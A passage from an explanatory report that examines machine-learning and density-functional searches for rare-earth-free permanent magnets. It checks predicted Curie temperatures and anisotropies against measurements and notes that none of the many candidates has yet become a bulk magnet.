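4. Predict the Curie or Néel temperature of each remaining compound.
5. List the ferromagnets for which both the boosted trees and the neural networks predict a Curie temperature above 500 K. For antiferromagnets, a Néel temperature above 100 K from the boosted trees is enough.

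The 2024 version lists 62 ferromagnets and 19 antiferromagnets. The 2025 version, with the larger database and retrained models, lists 25 ferromagnets and 13 antiferromagnets. Part of the drop probably comes from the second step, which removes more compounds as already known when the database is larger. Retraining may also have moved some compounds below the threshold.

Only the ferromagnetic candidates matter for motors. None of the screening steps involves laboratory work. Itani and colleagues write in 2024 that their candidates are "yet to be verified by experiments", and they encourage others to test them.

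### Predictions and measurements for six candidates

The main text of the 2024 version names 22 of the 62 ferromagnets. None of the 22 contains a rare earth, and 16 contain cobalt. Fourteen have the formula of a Heusler compound, typically two atoms of one transition metal, one atom of another, and one atom of an element such as silicon or aluminium. Physicists have studied these compounds since 1903, when Heusler found that an alloy of copper, manganese and aluminium was ferromagnetic although none of the three metals is ferromagnetic on its own.

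Several of the 14 are well-known materials. The paper's "MnCo2Si", for example, is Co2MnSi with the elements in a different order. *Heusler alloys for spintronic devices* (Elphick, Frost and colleagues, 2021) lists measured Curie temperatures for six of the 14, so the models can be checked on compounds that the team regarded as untested.

| Compound | Neural networks | Boosted trees | Random forest | Measured |
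|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co2MnSi | 823 K | 991 K | 662 K | 985 K |
| Co2MnGe | 767 K | 900 K | 803 K | 905 K |
| Co2MnSn | 802 K | 798 K | 767 K | 829 K |
| Co2MnGa | 740 K | 668 K | 648 K | 694 K |
| Co2MnAl | 805 K | 757 K | 700 K | 693 K |
| Co2FeAl | 912 K | 928 K | 907 K | 1,170 K |
| Average error | 124 K | 62 K | 134 K | |

The boosted trees did well, with an average error of 62 K, the same as Itani and colleagues found on their own test data. For five of the six compounds, the average error was 26 K. The other two models did little better than guessing 879 K, the average of the six measured values, for every compound, which would give an average error of 141 K.

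Agreement between the models is a poor guide to their accuracy. For Co2FeAl, the three predictions are within 21 K of one another, but all are more than 240 K too low. For Co2MnSi, they differ by 329 K, yet one is almost exactly right. All three models were trained on the same database, so they can make the same mistake, and requiring two predictions above 500 K is a weaker safeguard than it may appear.

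The measurements have errors too, but small ones. In *Magnetic and structural properties of Co2MnSi based Heusler compound*, Ahmed, Boyer and Niewczas (2018) heated a crystal of Co2MnSi and recorded its length. The rate of expansion peaked sharply at 1,017 K, where the magnetic order disappeared. This is 32 K above the usual value of 985 K. For Co2MnAl, *First-principles study of exchange stiffness constant of half-metallic Heusler alloys Co2MnZ* (2024) cites a measurement of 726 K instead of 693 K. If the table used these two values, the average error of the boosted trees would be 60 K.

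### A rule with two lines of arithmetic

Physicists could estimate these Curie temperatures long before NEMAD. Wurmehl and colleagues noticed that the Curie temperatures of cobalt-based Heusler compounds rise in a straight line with the magnetic moment. *Competition of L21 and XA Ordering in Fe2CoAl Heusler Alloy* (2019) gives their formula as

Tc = 23 + 181 M

where Tc is in kelvin and M is the moment per formula unit in Bohr magnetons, the standard unit for the moments of atoms. For many of these compounds M follows from the number of outer electrons, Z:

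M = Z − 24

Co2MnSi has 9 + 9 + 7 + 4 = 29 outer electrons, which gives a moment of 5 and a Curie temperature of 928 K. Across the six compounds, the rule is off by 88 K on average, which is worse than the boosted trees but better than the other two models. The comparison favours the rule somewhat, because Wurmehl and colleagues probably used several of these compounds to fit the line.

The straight line has also led to a successful prediction. Earlier reports gave Co2FeSi a moment of 5.18 and a Curie temperature of just over 980 K. *Geometric, electronic, and magnetic structure of Co2FeSi* uses the number of electrons to predict a moment of 6, then uses the line to predict a Curie temperature above 1,000 K. The researchers made a new sample with well-ordered atoms, and *Investigation of Co2FeSi* reports its measured Curie temperature as 1,100 ± 20 K.

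The statistical models apply more widely than the rule, which covers only one family of compounds. The boosted trees can produce an estimate for an oxide or a nitride as easily as for a Heusler compound. But the six compounds in the table test the models only on Heusler compounds, which are well studied.

### Candidates that the models probably overrate

TaCo2Al, another of the 22, gives some indication of how often the models list a mediocre compound, which a check on compounds known for their high Curie temperatures cannot show. The models predict Curie temperatures of 516, 609 and 729 K for it. Ames Lab's *Discovery of new high Curie temperature ferromagnets from database analysis* (2021) reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis, made a close relative, TaCo2Ga, with gallium in place of aluminium, and measured a Curie temperature of only 300 K.

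Aluminium and gallium have the same number of outer electrons, and swapping one for the other in the table's manganese compounds changes the Curie temperature by 1 K. TaCo2Al therefore probably loses its magnetism at a few hundred kelvin, well below the 500 K threshold. The straight-line rule gives 385 K for both tantalum compounds and for NbCo2Al, but the models predict between 605 and 770 K for NbCo2Al.

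When researchers sort hundreds of untested compounds by predicted temperature and keep the top tenth, they tend to keep compounds whose temperatures the model overestimates along with the truly good ones. The share of compounds on the final list that fall short of their predictions can therefore be higher than the model's average error suggests.

Some candidates are also difficult to make. The models predict a Curie temperature between 999 and 1,068 K for Co2FeGe, and Elphick and colleagues list 1,000 K. However, KC, Mahat and colleagues (2025), in *Tailoring properties of Heusler alloys by elemental substitution and electron counting*, report that this composition does not form a single phase, because the ingot separates into regions of different composition or structure. They suspect that the compound has too many electrons for its crystal structure to be stable. Replacing some of the cobalt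 or iron with manganese, which has fewer electrons, stabilises it. Using slightly more iron and less germanium also works, and Co2Fe1.25Ge0.75 forms a single phase with a Curie temperature of about 1,135 K.

Co2MnSb, for which the models predict a Curie temperature of 617 to 691 K, presents a similar problem. *Half-metallic compositional ranges for selected Heusler alloys* (2020) notes that only a fraction of the powder in the published measurements was Co2MnSb. A prediction made from a formula applies to a uniform material with exactly that composition, which synthesis may not produce.

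### What "previously unrecognized" means

The second step of the screening removed compounds already in NEMAD but did not check the wider literature, so it left in compounds reported elsewhere, such as the six in the table. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, describe two decades of experimental and theoretical work on Co2MnSi and compare their crystal with several earlier structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database.

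Such a familiar compound probably passed the filter for one of two reasons. The 2024 database drew on a single publisher, and much of the research on Heusler compounds appeared elsewhere. Alternatively, the program may have compared formulas as text and so treated "MnCo2Si" and "Co2MnSi" as different materials. Itani and colleagues do not describe how they matched the formulas. The random forest's prediction of 662 K favours the first explanation, since a forest trained on a correct measurement of Co2MnSi would be unlikely to be off by more than 300 K.

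The antiferromagnets include TiFeO3, which has the composition of ilmenite, the main ore of titanium. Its predicted Néel temperatures are 60 and 137 K.

These examples come from the 2024 list. The larger 2025 database should include more of the known compounds, but the method is the same, so "previously unrecognized" can only mean that a compound was missing from NEMAD. Confirming that nobody has measured these compounds would require searching the literature for each of the 25, under every way of writing its formula, which would take a few days at most.

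The claim became stronger as it spread. ASM International (2026), a society of materials engineers, repeated in its January magazine that the compounds "remain magnetic". In February the science news site SciTechDaily republished the release under the headline *Breakthrough AI Tool Identifies 25 Previously Unknown Magnetic Materials* (Potier, 2026), and the text now also called the 25 compounds "previously unknown".

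| | Press release | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the 25 | part of the database | the Materials Project, after the removal of everything in NEMAD |
| Behaviour when hot | they "remain magnetic" | models predict Curie temperatures above 500 K |
| Novelty | "previously unrecognized" | absent from NEMAD |

The first row is wrong, because the team selected the candidates from compounds that were not in the database. The release does not quote Itani or Jiadong Zang, the physics professor who supervised the study, making any of these claims about the 25 candidates. Zang says only that the team is "optimistic" that its database and advances in AI will make alternatives to today's permanent magnets achievable.

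### Could compounds like these be permanent magnets?

The threshold of 500 K is low for a motor. Nd2Fe14B has a Curie temperature of 588 K and still needs dysprosium or very fine grains to work at 450 K. In a hot motor, a compound with a Curie temperature of 500 K would be close to losing its magnetic order and would already have lost much of its magnetisation. But most of the candidates named in 2024 are well above the threshold. All three models predict Curie temperatures above 588 K for 20 of the 22, so many of them should stay magnetic in a motor even if the predictions have sizeable errors.

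The weakness of the Heusler candidates is low magnetic anisotropy, which the screening did not consider. Most Heusler compounds are cubic, and cubic symmetry cancels the main source of anisotropy. Suppose each of the three cube axes lowers the energy by K cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the magnetisation and that axis. The three values of cos²θ always add up to 1, so the total reduction is K whichever way the magnetisation points. Only much smaller effects remain to hold the magnetisation in place.

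Co2MnSi, for example, has a room-temperature saturation magnetisation of 1.26 T, calculated from the moment and crystal dimensions that Ahmed and colleagues measured. This is higher than that of SmCo5 and would allow an energy product of up to 315 kJ/m³, less than the 400 kJ/m³ of a common neodymium grade but still useful. To reach a hardness parameter of 1, Co2MnSi would need an anisotropy constant of roughly 1.26 MJ/m³, about 25 times that of iron, which is also cubic.

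The measured coercivities are correspondingly small. Ahmed and colleagues found about 20 oersted, or 0.002 T, at every temperature from 4 K to room temperature. The two commercial motor grades discussed earlier withstand an opposing field about 300 times as strong, even at 180 °C. Co2FeSi has a Curie temperature of 1,100 K, but its coercivity is only about 0.001 T and it keeps 0.3% of its magnetisation when the field is removed. *Equiatomic quaternary Heusler alloys* (2016) reports that CoFeCrGe, a relative of the candidate VFeCoGe, stays ferromagnetic up to 866 K but has no measurable hysteresis.

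The experimenters did not prepare these samples as permanent magnets. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, annealed their alloy for two weeks, which removes defects that can hinder magnetic reversal. Finer grains might raise the coercivity somewhat, but no grain treatment can raise it above the anisotropy field. Most research on these compounds has had the opposite aim. Elphick and colleagues review them for use in hard-disk read heads and magnetic memory, where low coercivity can be an advantage.

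A few Heusler compounds do have strong anisotropy. *New highly-anisotropic Rh-based Heusler compound for magnetic recording* (2020) proposes one that contains rhodium, a heavy element with strong spin–orbit coupling. A disk coating needs very little metal, but a motor needs kilograms. Three of the 22 candidates contain the precious metals rhodium or palladium. By weight, LiFeRh2 is about 77% rhodium, Fe3RhN is 36% rhodium, and Fe3PdN is 37% palladium. A 2 kg magnet of Fe3PdN would contain over 700 g of palladium, and the neodymium magnet it would replace costs a carmaker perhaps $125 to $250.

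The screening could have excluded many unsuitable compounds with little extra work. One filter could have removed cubic compounds, because the Materials Project gives each compound's crystal structure, and another could have removed compounds containing precious metals. The team was looking for high transition temperatures, as the title of the 2024 version states, and the list serves that purpose reasonably well. However, describing the candidates as a step towards replacing rare-earth magnets depends on a property that the team did not predict.

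### From a list to a laboratory

As of early December 2026, no laboratory appeared to have reported making or measuring any of the 25 candidates to test the predictions. The follow-up work with NEMAD by Mahata and Priefer and by Burganova and colleagues was computational, and neither group tested the New Hampshire candidates.

Other groups have used older, simpler methods to find candidates, and have then made and tested them. *Statistics on magnetic properties of Co compounds* describes how the Davis researchers who made TaCo2Ga compiled data on more than 13,000 cobalt compounds and sorted them by structure type, cobalt content and magnetic order. In some structure types, every compound with a known magnetic order was a ferromagnet. The team looked for unmeasured compounds of those types and chose TaCo2Ga, La6Co13Bi and Nd2Co3. It calculated their magnetic order from quantum mechanics, then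 made all three and confirmed that they were ferromagnetic. La6Co13Bi has a Curie temperature of 550 K, but both it and Nd2Co3 contain rare earths.

Andriy Palasyuk and Tyler Del Rose at Ames Lab, a US government laboratory in Iowa, made alloys that a statistical model had proposed and found that the model had successfully predicted their Curie temperatures (Ames Lab, *Researchers use AI to find new magnetic materials without critical elements*).

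The Davis team also searched its collection for known ferromagnets whose anisotropy nobody had measured, an approach better suited to finding permanent magnets. It made one of them, the rare-earth-free compound Co2Mg, and found that at room temperature its magnetisation aligns most easily along a single axis, the kind of anisotropy a permanent magnet needs. NEMAD would allow a similar search on a larger scale, among its many ferromagnets with high measured Curie temperatures.

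## Physical calculation: searches that target anisotropy and stability, and what they led to

The 2024 version of NEMAD lists some 2,600 ferromagnets with Curie temperatures above 600 K, but it does not record their anisotropy. Physicists can calculate a compound's anisotropy from the positions of its atoms, even if no one has made the compound. Over the past decade, several groups have used such calculations to search for rare-earth-free magnets. They have proposed far more candidates than the New Hampshire team's 25 and have made a few of them.

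### From a crystal structure to a predicted magnet

The calculations use density functional theory, the standard method for working out a material's properties from quantum mechanics. The program works with the density of electrons at each point in the crystal instead of tracking every electron separately, and an approximate term accounts for most of the complicated ways electrons affect one another. The researcher supplies the type and position of each atom, and the program returns the crystal's total energy and magnetic moment.

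A search begins with a supply of crystal structures. Researchers take known structures and swap in other elements, or they have a program invent new arrangements. They then calculate the formation energy per atom,

E_f = (E − n₁E₁ − n₂E₂ − …)/N

where E is the total energy of the formula's atoms in the compound, n₁ is the number of atoms of the first element, E₁ is the energy per atom of that pure element, and N is the total number of atoms. If the result is negative, the compound has less energy than its separate elements.

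A compound with a negative formation energy can still break up into other compounds, so researchers also calculate its distance from the convex hull. For two elements A and B, they plot the formation energies of all known compounds against the share of B and connect the lowest points with a line that bends only upwards. Suppose A3B and AB lie on this line, with formation energies of −60 and −100 meV per atom. A new compound A5B3 falls midway between them, where the line is at −80. If its formation energy is −55, it is 25 meV per atom above the hull and could release energy by splitting into A3B and AB. Chemists can often make such a compound anyway, for example by cooling it too quickly for the atoms to rearrange. Many searches therefore include compounds up to 50 or 100 meV per atom above the hull.

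Dividing the moment by the volume gives the magnetisation. To get the anisotropy, researchers include spin–orbit coupling, calculate the energy with the magnetisation along two different crystal axes, and divide the difference by the volume:

K = (E_a − E_c)/V

A positive value means that the magnetisation prefers the c axis, as a permanent magnet requires. *Metastable cobalt nitride structures with high magnetic anisotropy for rare-earth free magnets* (2016) predicts an anisotropy of 2.45 MJ/m³ for one structure, a difference of only 0.2 meV per cobalt atom. An anisotropy of 1 MJ/m³ is therefore around a thousandth of the 100 meV that researchers allow for stability, and small numerical errors can exceed it.

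The Curie temperature comes last. The program calculates how strongly each pair of magnetic atoms is coupled, and the simplest estimate, the mean-field approximation, treats each atom as if it responded only to the average of its neighbours. With one kind of magnetic atom, this gives

Tc = 2J₀/(3k_B)

where J₀ is the sum of one atom's couplings to all the others and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Real neighbours fluctuate together, and the approximation usually gives too high a temperature.

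### One search from start to finish

Jami, Bhagat and Bhattacharya (2025), in *Data-driven high-throughput search*, applied these steps to compounds of two elements from the Materials Project.

| Requirement | Compounds left |
|---|---|
| Two elements | about 20,000 |
| At least one metal from the iron row of the periodic table, no rare earths | 8,372 |
| Hexagonal or tetragonal crystal | 2,496 |
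| At most 20 atoms in the repeating unit, magnetisation above 0.5 T | 560 |
| Negative formation energy | 336 |
| Within 50 meV per atom of the convex hull | 200 |
| Contains iron, cobalt, nickel, manganese or chromium | 72 |
| No oxides and no costly metals such as platinum | 56 |
| Anisotropy above 0.5 MJ/m³ along a single easy axis | 18 |
| Calculated Curie temperature above 650 K | 10 |

The team narrowed the candidates to 56 using only data already in the Materials Project. Of these, 27 turned out to have easy-plane rather than easy-axis anisotropy, so removing cubic crystals is only a first step.

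After checking the literature, Jami and colleagues proposed two of the ten as new, ZnFe and Fe8N. But Fe8N is another way of writing Fe16N2, an iron nitride that researchers have studied for decades. The team did not make ZnFe, but calculated that it has a magnetisation of 1.15 T, an anisotropy of 0.76 MJ/m³ and a hardness parameter of 0.85. Its formation energy is −14 meV per atom, so it is barely more stable than a mixture of iron and zinc.

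### Where the calculations fail, and what NEMAD could add

The other compounds on the list are a useful test because experimenters had already measured many of them. Jami and colleagues collected the following results.

| Compound | Calculated Curie temperature | Measured transition | Measured magnetic order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeSn | 1,029 K | 368 K | antiferromagnetic |
| CrSb | 856 K | 710 K | antiferromagnetic |
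| Mn2Sb | 2,270 K | about 550 K | ferrimagnetic |
| Fe2P | 787 K | about 210 K | ferromagnetic |
| Fe8N | 1,585 K | about 813 K | ferromagnetic |
| FeB (its stable form) | 552 K | 598 K | ferromagnetic |

FeSn and CrSb cannot be permanent magnets. They passed the filters because the team, like the Materials Project, at first assumed that every compound was ferromagnetic. In Mn2Sb, a ferrimagnet, the magnetic moments on two kinds of manganese site oppose each other and partly cancel. Finding the true arrangement of moments requires calculating the energy of many possible arrangements, which the team did for ZnFe but could not easily do for thousands of compounds.

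Fe2P is indeed ferromagnetic, but its calculated Curie temperature is nearly 580 K too high. Because the mean-field approximation overestimates Curie temperatures, Jami and colleagues raised their threshold from 550 to 650 K. That 100 K margin was far too small for Fe2P, which loses its ferromagnetism well below room temperature.

The calculated anisotropies are closer to experiment. For Fe2P, the calculated value is 2.15 MJ/m³ and the measured value is 2.32. For the layered form of iron–nickel, they are 0.79 and about 1. The agreement is worse for FeB, where the calculated value is 0.98 and the measured value is roughly 0.4.

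NEMAD is strong in measured magnetic order and transition temperatures, which these searches lack. Looking up the ten finalists there would have ruled out several of them in minutes. For unmeasured compounds, statistical models trained on NEMAD predict transition temperatures with realistic errors of about 90 to 115 K. The mean-field values for the three true ferromagnets in the table are off by 465 K on average. Those three compounds are a small and unrepresentative sample, and better physical methods exist, but these methods take much more computing time.

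Jami and colleagues also left out oxides, because density functional theory poorly describes the strong interactions between electrons in many of them. Oxides include the hard ferrites, which are already widely used as rare-earth-free magnets. Statistical models are also less accurate for oxides than for alloys, but their predictions are based on measurements.

NEMAD doesn't include anisotropies or atomic positions, but Schoener and colleagues matched 3,821 of its entries that list Curie temperatures to measured crystal structures. Researchers could exclude compounds from that set that contain rare earths, have cubic crystal structures or have low Curie temperatures, then calculate the anisotropy of the rest. Because these compounds exist and their Curie temperatures are known, the search would need only the anisotropy calculation, which density functional theory does reasonably well. However,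 it could find only overlooked compounds, not new ones.

### Novomag and Fe3CoB2

The longest-running American effort is Novomag, a collaboration between the University of Texas at Austin, Iowa State University and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. Its public collection, the *Novomag magnetic materials database* (2025), has 3,826 entries with calculated properties, including anisotropy. More than 300 are iron-based structures without rare earths that the team found with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with random arrangements of atoms, combines pieces of them into new arrangements, keeps those with the lowest energy, and repeats. Sakurai (2020) reports that many of these structures have better magnetic properties than existing rare-earth-free magnets, but this compares calculations for perfect crystals with real materials.

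Novomag's best-known result is an iron–cobalt boride. Iron–cobalt alloys are usually cubic, but adding a third element can break that symmetry. Xia, Sakurai and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating the discovery of novel magnetic materials using machine learning–guided adaptive feedback*, took 11,916 known three-element structures and replaced the elements with iron, cobalt and boron in all six possible orders and at five slightly different volumes. This gave 357,480 hypothetical crystals, and they later added 12,755 random ones. The team used a graph neural network to estimate formation energies, then ran physical calculations on about 2,500 of the most promising structures. They retrained the network on the first results and ran it again.

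This left 36 structures, covering 22 compositions, with a magnetisation of at least 1 T and an energy within 100 meV per atom of the hull. The genetic algorithm found another 557 suitable structures with those compositions. Of the 593 structures in this chemical family that were magnetic and stable enough, seven, or about 1%, exceeded the anisotropy threshold of 1 MJ/m³.

The team made one of the seven, Fe3CoB2, which was the closest to the hull, at 22.8 meV per atom. They melted the elements together, cooled them rapidly, and confirmed with X-rays that the predicted structure had formed. The measured magnetisation at 10 K was 1.39 T, compared with a calculated 1.40 T. The measured anisotropy was 1.2 MJ/m³ at 10 K and 1.0 MJ/m³ at room temperature, compared with a calculated 1.34 MJ/m³.

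The anisotropy measurement was indirect. In fields of 3 to 7 T, the magnetisation M of a sample with randomly oriented grains approaches saturation as

M = Ms(1 − A/H²) + χH

where χ is a small correction and A is proportional to (K1/Ms)². Strong anisotropy makes the last grains hard to turn, so A is large. Because K1 is squared, the fit gives its size but not its sign, and cannot show by itself whether the moments prefer an axis or a plane.

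The sample's coercivity was only 0.022 T. The team had not tried to make a magnet, so better processing could raise it, but only within the limit set by the anisotropy field, which is 1.86 T at room temperature. By Coey's rule of thumb, years of development might produce a coercivity of 20 to 30% of that field, or 0.37 to 0.56 T. The material would need a coercivity above half its magnetisation, or 0.68 T, to deliver its full energy product. Xia and colleagues consider the material suitable because its anisotropy field is about 2% above a published minimum of 1.35 times its magnetisation. The stricter requirement of a hardness parameter above 1 would need an anisotropy field of 2.7 T.

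In a March 2026 conference talk, *AI and Quantum Approaches for an Informed Search of Rare-Earth-Free Magnets*, Chelikowsky describes the anisotropy of Fe3CoB2 as approaching that of Nd2Fe14B, but the measured value is about a fifth of Nd2Fe14B's. Chelikowsky also reports that none of the other compounds from the team's iron–cobalt searches should rival Fe3CoB2.

### The cobalt nitrides

The Novomag team also made two new forms of cobalt nitride. In *Magnetism of new metastable cobalt-nitride compounds*, Balasubramanian, Zhao and colleagues (2018) condensed cobalt vapour in a cold gas that contained nitrogen. The nitrogen flow determined which structure formed. One setting produced hexagonal particles about 16 nm across, and a slightly higher one produced rhombohedral particles about 15 nm across. Both had a composition close to Co3N. The structures that explained the X-ray patterns came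 from the genetic algorithm.

| | Hexagonal Co3N | Rhombohedral Co3N |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated formation energy per atom | +964 meV | +71 meV |
| Magnetisation, calculated | 1.51 T | 0.83 T |
| Magnetisation, measured | 1.28 T | 0.73 T |
| Anisotropy, measured | 1.01 MJ/m³ | 1.04 MJ/m³ |
| Curie temperature | about 550 K | about 450 K |
| Decomposes above | 615 K | 605 K |

The hexagonal form's distance above the hull is almost ten times the usual limit, so every search described here would have excluded it. The plasma supplied single nitrogen atoms that could react, and the particles cooled before the nitrogen could escape. Distance from the hull therefore indicates how difficult a compound is to make and keep, but it doesn't strictly determine whether the compound can be made.

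Makers sinter neodymium magnets at around 1,000 °C, but this compound breaks down into cobalt and nitrogen gas at about 340 °C, so its particles would have to be formed into a dense magnet at a much lower temperature. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimate that such a magnet could in principle have an energy product of 318 kJ/m³, but they measured only thin layers of particles. With the particles aligned, the coercivity was 0.42 T at 10 K, a respectable 21% of the anisotropy field, but fell to 0.2 T at room temperature.

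*Securing America’s future through rare-earth-free magnets* (2021), from the US standards institute NIST, also reports the neutron measurements that gave the Curie temperature of about 550 K. The rhombohedral form would lose its magnetism at about the temperature of a hot motor. According to NIST, the team had found partners in industry and at the Air Force Research Laboratory to develop its materials.

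### More iron and cobalt compounds

The same methods have since produced several more lists. *Machine learning-accelerated discovery of iron cobalt phosphides as rare-earth-free magnets* covers more than 850,000 structures. Sixteen were more stable than the known compounds around them, and five of these had a magnetisation above 1 T. The best, Fe7CoP4, is essentially Fe2P with one iron atom in eight replaced by cobalt. Fe2P has a Curie temperature of only 210 K, so anyone who wants to make Fe7CoP4 should first look at measurements on similar phosphides, which NEMAD is well suited to finding.

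*Accelerated discovery and design of Fe-Co-Zr magnets with tunable magnetic anisotropy* (2025) reports nine new stable compounds of iron, cobalt and zirconium and 81 within 100 meV per atom of the convex hull. After some adjustments to the composition, the highest anisotropy was 1.1 MJ/m³. A March 2026 talk, *Machine-Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Magnetic Materials*, describes a search of over 300,000 structures that found three iron–cobalt sulphides above 1 T. All these values are calculated.

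| Compound | Magnetisation | Anisotropy | Hardness parameter | Upper limit on energy product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fe3CoB2, measured at room temperature | 1.35 T | 1.0 MJ/m³ | 0.83 | 363 kJ/m³ |
| Hexagonal Co3N, measured at 10 K | 1.28 T | 1.01 MJ/m³ | 0.88 | 326 kJ/m³ |
| Rhombohedral Co3N, measured | 0.73 T | 1.04 MJ/m³ | 1.57 | 106 kJ/m³ |
| Fe7CoP4, calculated | 1.03 T | 0.83 MJ/m³ | 0.99 | 211 kJ/m³ |
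| Fe17Co4S4, calculated | 1.9 T | 0.64 MJ/m³ | 0.47 | 718 kJ/m³ |
| ZnFe, calculated | 1.15 T | 0.76 MJ/m³ | 0.85 | 264 kJ/m³ |
| Nd2Fe14B | 1.61 T | 4.9 MJ/m³ | 1.54 | 516 kJ/m³ |

The anisotropies all lie near 1 MJ/m³, as expected from the weak spin–orbit coupling of iron and cobalt. At that anisotropy, a compound can have a hardness parameter above 1 only if its magnetisation is below about 1.1 T, which limits the energy product to about 250 kJ/m³. That would still be enough for many uses outside cars.

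A few predictions are higher. In *Machine learning-driven discovery of hard magnetic materials using high-throughput computation and screening*, Halder, Paudyal and colleagues searched 48,000 structures and predicted an anisotropy of 1.76 MJ/m³ for Fe6CoB2, with a magnetisation above 1.3 T. They also mention energy products of more than 600 kJ/m³, but such a magnet would need an anisotropy of at least 2.4 MJ/m³ to have a hardness parameter of 1, and neither of the two compounds they single out reaches that. Compounds of manganese and bismuth may have higher anisotropy, because bismuth is heavy and has strong spin–orbit coupling. *AI-accelerated quantum exploration of high-anisotropy magnetic materials MnBiX*, another talk from March 2026, describes a graph network that predicts anisotropy without a separate calculation for each structure.

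### The European Novamag database

Novamag, with an "a", is a separate, EU-funded project. Its researchers looked for anisotropic compounds by running a genetic algorithm, stretching cubic crystals along one axis, and replacing some of the atoms in known compounds (Nieves, Arapan and colleagues, 2019, *Database of novel magnetic materials for high-performance permanent magnet development*).

The database combines calculated and experimental results and has fields for anisotropy, Curie temperature, coercivity and energy product. Nieves and colleagues recommend that users first select crystals with a single main axis (space groups 75 to 194), a magnetisation above 1 T, a negative formation energy and more than 50% iron. They say a good permanent magnet should also have a Curie temperature above 600 K and an anisotropy above 1 MJ/m³. In 2019 they described laboratory tests of the most promising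 phases as the next step and discussed how experimenters might do them.

### Generative models

Generative models might produce new types of structure, whereas swapping elements in known structures can't. MatterGen, from Microsoft, is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random arrangements of atoms into plausible crystals through many small corrections. A user can specify the elements or a property such as high magnetisation.

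Tao, Ridwan and colleagues (2026), in *High-throughput Discovery of Magnetic Rare Earth Transition Metal Alloys*, used MatterGen to generate 239,770 structures across 3,138 compositions. They narrowed these to 7,178 with a fast statistical model of the forces between atoms, then to 344 with density functional theory. Five were on the convex hull, but the team did not make any of them.

All 344 compounds contain yttrium or samarium, so this was not a search for rare-earth-free magnets. Some would need less rare earth than Nd2Fe14B. For example, SmFe12 has one samarium atom in thirteen and a calculated magnetisation of 1.84 T. But since April 2025 China has required export licences for samarium and yttrium, though not for neodymium. The iron-rich compounds with the highest magnetisation were also less stable than the best cobalt-rich ones.

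Tao and colleagues cite NEMAD as earlier work but took their reference energies from the Materials Project, which contains errors. For example, it lists GdCo2, a compound that exists, at 1.63 eV per atom above the convex hull, because the standard calculation mishandles gadolinium's 4f electrons. The team chose samarium to avoid this problem and kept its 4f electrons fixed. This is adequate for calculating stability and magnetisation, but not for anisotropy, which in rare-earth magnets comes mainly from the 4f electrons.

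Tao and colleagues' fast model reproduced total energies almost perfectly, but its distances from the hull correlated only moderately (0.40 to 0.65) with the properly calculated ones, because these distances are small differences between large energies. They find it reassuring that all five stable structures had passed the fast model. However, they ran the proper calculations only on structures that had passed, so they could not have noticed any that the model wrongly rejected.

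Both searches are also limited to crystals with small repeating units. MatterGen works with up to 20 atoms per unit, the same limit that Jami and colleagues set to save computing time, while Nd2Fe14B has 68. In *The Possibility of New Ultra-Strong Complex Magnet Materials*, Snyder (2025) questions whether a search is broad enough if it would miss Nd2Fe14B, as both of these would. Snyder estimates that researchers have examined perhaps 1% of the roughly 100,000 relevant four-element combinations.

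Newer models may also let searches avoid assuming that every candidate is ferromagnetic. *Magnetic crystal generation with site-resolved magnetic moments via Gaussian-mixture retargeting* (October 2026) is about generating each atom's magnetic moment together with the crystal.

### Ames National Laboratory and MagNex

The Curie-temperature model that Palasyuk and Del Rose tested at Ames combines measured Curie temperatures with theoretical features such as electronic structure. Ames Lab reports that the test alloys contained cerium, zirconium and iron, and says the aim is to make magnets without critical elements. Cerium is a rare earth, but it is cheap and plentiful. The test showed that the model works for new alloys, but only for predicting Curie temperature.

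In June 2026 the laboratory presented a broader plan by Prashant Singh, one of the model's developers. Ames National Laboratory's *Ames Lab scientist provides AI-driven roadmap for future permanent magnet design* describes a combination of physical theory, large-scale simulation and AI models that can reason about a design problem. A researcher would state requirements in a dialogue with a tool such as Singh's DuctGPT, and the system would also consider the price and availability of each element. Singh argues that a model trained only on data will predict only within the range of those data, while one that includes physics can go beyond it. The poor results for coercivity with NEMAD support his point about models trained only on data, but the approach he proposes is still a plan, and the announcement does not include a new magnet.

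Materials Nexus, a British company, announced a finished material. New Atlas' *AI discovers new rare-earth-free magnet at 200 times the speed of man* reported in June 2024 that the company's software had screened more than 100 million compositions and arrived at a magnet called MagNex within three months. The company said the materials cost 20% as much as those of rare-earth magnets and produced 70% less carbon emissions. It gave no magnetisation, coercivity or energy product, so the low cost per kilogram doesn't show whether MagNex is cheaper for a given magnetic performance.

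The company then worked with the University of Sheffield for a year on a publicly funded project called DREAM. The software produced a new shortlist every three months, according to the university's *Collaboration rapidly develops rare-earth-free materials*. The Sheffield team made the alloys, measured their structure and magnetic properties, and returned the results for the next round. At the end, they 3D-printed a small demonstration piece from the best alloy. By early December 2026, neither partner appeared to have published the measurements. The university says the approach can shorten development from about five years to one. This is a smaller gain than the factor of 200 in the 2024 announcement, though that figure may refer only to the discovery stage.

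### From candidates to bulk magnets

A bulk magnet here means a solid block, with its grains aligned, whose energy product someone has measured.

| Search | Considered | Final candidates | Made | Bulk magnets with published values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron–cobalt borides (Xia and colleagues) | about 370,000 structures | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Cobalt nitrides (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | no total given | 2 | 2, as nanoparticles | 0 |
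| Iron–cobalt phosphides | over 850,000 structures | 5 | none reported | 0 |
| Iron–cobalt–zirconium | no total given | 90 | none reported | 0 |
| Iron–cobalt sulphides | over 300,000 structures | 3 | none reported | 0 |
| Halder and colleagues | 48,000 structures | 2 singled out | none reported | 0 |
| Jami and colleagues | about 20,000 compounds | 10, one of them new | 0 | 0 |
| Tao and colleagues (with rare earths) | 239,770 structures | 344 | 0 | 0 |
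| Ames (with cerium) | no total given | no total given | several alloys | 0 |
| MagNex | over 100 million compositions | several shortlists | several alloys | 0 |

The New Hampshire list is typical, with 25 candidates and none made. The calculations still have some value despite the zeros in the last column, because where experimenters made a predicted compound, its structure and magnetisation roughly matched the calculations. Laboratories rarely publish failed attempts, so they may have tried more candidates than the table suggests.

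But the figures do show that a lack of candidates is not holding the search back. Xia and colleagues write that their method can take a compound from prediction to synthesis in days, but in the four years since, nobody has reported making a magnet from Fe3CoB2. Another 25 or 344 candidates will help little unless they have much higher anisotropy or are much easier to process.

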